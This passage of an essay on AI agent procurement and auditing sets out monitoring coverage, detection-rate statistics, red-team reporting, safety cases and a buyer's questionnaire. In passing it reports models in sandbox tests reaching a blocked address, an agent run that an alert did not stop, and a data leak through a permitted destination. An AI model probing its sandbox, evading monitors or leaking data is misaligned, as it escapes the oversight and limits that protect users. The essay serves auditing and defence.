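Politicians have given less attention to evidence about the sandbox. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article from September 2026, complained that none of the remedies then proposed for the Hugging Face attack dealt with the design of sandboxes or the rules for running dangerous tests. That was fair at the time, but official guidance on both followed within weeks. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that three US agencies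 published on 16 October. They include limiting an agent's network access to a strict list, and checking that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. A developer that does this will have records of the checks, which it can easily show to an auditor.

The claim that somebody would notice a failure is the easiest of the three to overstate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These are targets, and a buyer or auditor should ask how often the company meets them.

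Coverage matters as much as speed. If failures are equally likely in monitored and unmonitored activity, then

P(detected) = share of activity monitored × share of monitored failures detected

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the failures it could see. METR and Redwood estimated that 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents is eligible for monitoring. At that coverage, the monitor would catch only about 71% to 89% of all failures, or less if agents failed more often in the exempt activity.

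A developer can measure the detection rate by planting incidents. If the monitor catches 29 of 29 independent planted incidents, the developer can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Claiming at least 95% with the same confidence requires catching 59 of 59. The US agencies recommend the related method of placing canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. OpenAI already has data of this kind. It described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents in October, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

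Such a drill takes few resources compared with building the monitor, which OpenAI estimates adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The drill should continue until somebody stops the agent, because an alert alone did not end OpenAI's ExploitGym run in June.

### What to report with each result

Kaur offers a template with 22 fields for reporting a test in which no attack succeeded. A buyer can manage with far fewer. The table lists the most useful fields, with an estimated cost to the developer for each.

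| Field | What a reader can learn from it | Extra work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | Whether 1,000 trials were 1,000 separate prompts or one long campaign | None |
| Trials and successes, in that unit | The upper bound on the success rate | None |
| Responses per prompt, and how far related prompts gave the same result | How much independent evidence the trials contain | A calculation from existing logs |
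| Success rate against a system known to be weak | Whether the test could have found a problem | Another run of the test |
| Success rate of new kinds of attack | Whether the developer tuned the model to the old ones | New attacks |
| Claim that the result supports | Whether the vendor's marketing goes further than its evidence | One sentence |

Kaur writes that a laboratory already holds all the data the template requires when it runs the test. That is true of the counts, which ought to be in any developer's logs, but less convincing for the comparison with a weak system, which Kaur says laboratories almost never report. It is reasonable to ask for the counts in every case, and for the comparisons as well where a failure could do serious harm.

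The last field in the table is probably the most useful to someone who doesn't know statistics. If a developer runs 520 prompts to look for a failure that may occur once in 10,000 tries, and finds none, Kaur would let the developer claim only that the failure rate is probably below one in 174. "We observed no failures" is also true, but most readers would take it to mean much more.

A completed checklist could still create false confidence. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly and score well. Some checklist items make this harder. Developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notable disagreed. The standard is for chemical and biological benchmarks, but McCaslin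 and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other fields, such as cybersecurity.

### The right to learn later that a test was faulty

A result can also turn out to be wrong months after publication. In an October 2026 commentary, SC Media described a hypothetical testing firm that discovers, three months later, that it set up a customer's test environment incorrectly, and asked whether the firm could say which of the customer's runs had used that environment.

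The commentary proposes three contract terms. The tester would keep a dated record of every run, including the environment version, the network access actually in force, the intended targets, and the model and its safeguards. It would notify a customer about a serious defect in any environment used in the customer's runs, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. The customer could also require the tester to check its old runs for the defect and report the result.

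These terms meet all five conditions. They concern specific runs, they reveal nothing useful to attackers, and an auditor can check the records. Logging the information during a run takes little work, but the information may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards because logs expire and settings change. The duty to notify is narrow enough that a tester wouldn't have to report every bug to every customer.

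The terms would have been useful in the Irregular cases, where a fault in one firm's environments affected several developers. They would help the insurance company only indirectly, because it buys an agent from the vendor, and the vendor is the testing firm's customer. The procurement head therefore needs a further clause requiring the vendor to pass on any notice that affects the results it gave her.

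### Safety cases

Test results and run records still have to support a conclusion. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

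Containment is one of the three technical parts of the proposal, along with alignment training and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would repeatedly attack their sandboxes using versions of the model still in training, test every service the model could access, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The guidelines don't cover deployment, so they would not have produced a safety case for the browser agent.

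The review process may be the most valuable part. According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, another team member would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the people responsible for the run would have to answer. Any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and the discovery of a new flaw that might invalidate it would trigger a plan for pausing the affected runs.

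A dissent might have caught the problem behind the leak from Claude Cowork, which went through a permitted destination. A safety case would have had to include the assumption that every permitted destination was harmless, and a colleague whose job was to attack the argument might well have questioned that assumption.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice. Full implementation matters because every reviewer with a veto works for the company that wants the run to continue.

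Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, arguing that specific rules matter less than a company's culture. This is a serious objection to relying on paperwork, since a careless company can write a safety case carelessly. Outsiders can't inspect a culture directly, but an auditor would at least have a reason to look harder if dissent never changed anything or nobody ever used a veto.

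### How much assurance to ask for

An auditor's conclusion depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

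Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they change. Buyers could then tell whether a favourable result still applies to the current product, which they often can't do now. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, which would answer the complaint that the White House accord lets companies choose lenient auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and could benefit from more audits, although the paper discloses their affiliations.

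Cost is a stronger objection at the higher levels. AI Central argues that mandatory audits and embedded evaluators require legal and compliance departments that only the largest developers can easily afford. A graded system can reduce the burden. For example, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are not among the most capable, starts with cheap preliminary evaluations.

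A small vendor should still answer questions about prompt injection, because even a weak model can forward a medical record. Once a company of ten people has run the test, reporting the number of attacks and successes takes almost no extra work, but it is reasonable to excuse the company from hosting six outside evaluators.

Common standards would also save small vendors from having to answer a different questionnaire for each customer, but the main efforts are at an early stage. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes work that could later inform formal standards, but it imposes none. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz.

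### A request the insurance company could send

The procurement head doesn't need to wait for a standard. Her request could fit on one page. The left column of the table gives its full text, and the right column shows what a developer could answer today. The answers combine facts about several companies' products because no single developer has published all of these facts.

| The request | An answer available today |
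|---|---|
| Which model version and which safeguards will our clerks use? Would they be the same if we built our own interface? | The vendor knows this. With Anthropic, the answer to the second question would be no, because its API comes without the safeguards in its browser products. |
| In how many browser scenarios did you attack that exact configuration, how many times each, and in how many did any attack succeed? | For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in none with auto mode on and in 11 with no safeguards. It has not published a result for the detectors alone. |
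| Who wrote the attacks, against which version, and did they adapt to the current safeguards? | Professional red-teamers wrote them, apparently against Opus 4.7. Nothing in the card suggests that they adapted them. |
| How well did the same attacks work on a weaker system? | They succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. |
| How often do the safeguards block legitimate work? | Anthropic's injection results don't include this. A developer could measure it by running ordinary tasks. |
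| If a page misleads the agent, what can the agent reach on our computers and network? Who has tried to get further, and what happened? | A list of files and addresses, and a result like Perplexity's: 108 attempts by nine models, no exit from the virtual machine, and a blocked address that four models reached before a repair. |
| What share of our sessions will you monitor? How many planted incidents did you catch, and how soon did somebody stop the agent? | The share monitored and the target times. The vendor can add counts from drills if it has run any. |
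| Will you tell us if you learn that one of these tests was faulty, or if an update makes an answer out of date? | Yes, if the vendor keeps records of its runs. |

The vendor can answer all of these questions without revealing a working attack. Anthropic could probably supply the missing result for the detectors alone by rerunning its existing test.

VentureBeat suggests buying only if the vendor has also tested the model against an attacker that adapts to it, and someone outside the company has tried to break it too. A buyer can reasonably require both for an agent that reads medical claims. A vendor of a simpler tool could offer a public benchmark result instead.

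The procurement head also has to avoid punishing the vendor that answers most fully, because a blank answer looks better than 11 broken scenarios. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test to government action in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think such action should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. She can follow that principle by deciding, before any answers arrive, to rate a blank no higher than the worst figure she receives. She should also credit vendors for faults they found, reported and repaired.

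### What the buyer still has to test

Even a complete answer describes only the vendor's test environment. The insurance company's agent will have its own instructions, permissions and data, so VentureBeat advises buyers to run an injection test on their own installation and to set the pass mark in advance.

The company could build a copy of the claims department with invented customers and dummy mailboxes, and have a security firm write 60 scenarios around the kinds of emails, repair estimates and web forms its clerks handle. If no attack succeeds and the scenarios are independent, the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed has a 95% upper bound of about 4.9%. That is a weak guarantee for a department that opens thousands of emails a week. The test is better at finding particular mistakes, such as a shared folder that the agent can open but doesn't need. The firm should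 also try the attacks on the agent with its safeguards off, if the vendor allows it, to check that the attacks can work. Running a few hundred ordinary claims through the agent would show how often the safeguards interfere with normal work.

Two other checks need no clever attacks. A technician can try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the agent's environment, which tests the company's network settings along with the vendor's. Someone can also trigger an alert on a Friday evening without warning the staff and time how long they take to stop the agent.

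The company should repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the model or its own technicians change the agent's permissions. If the agent forwards even one dummy medical file to a stranger, more trials will mainly give a better estimate of how often that happens. Stopping the agent from sending anything to an unfamiliar address would protect customers sooner.
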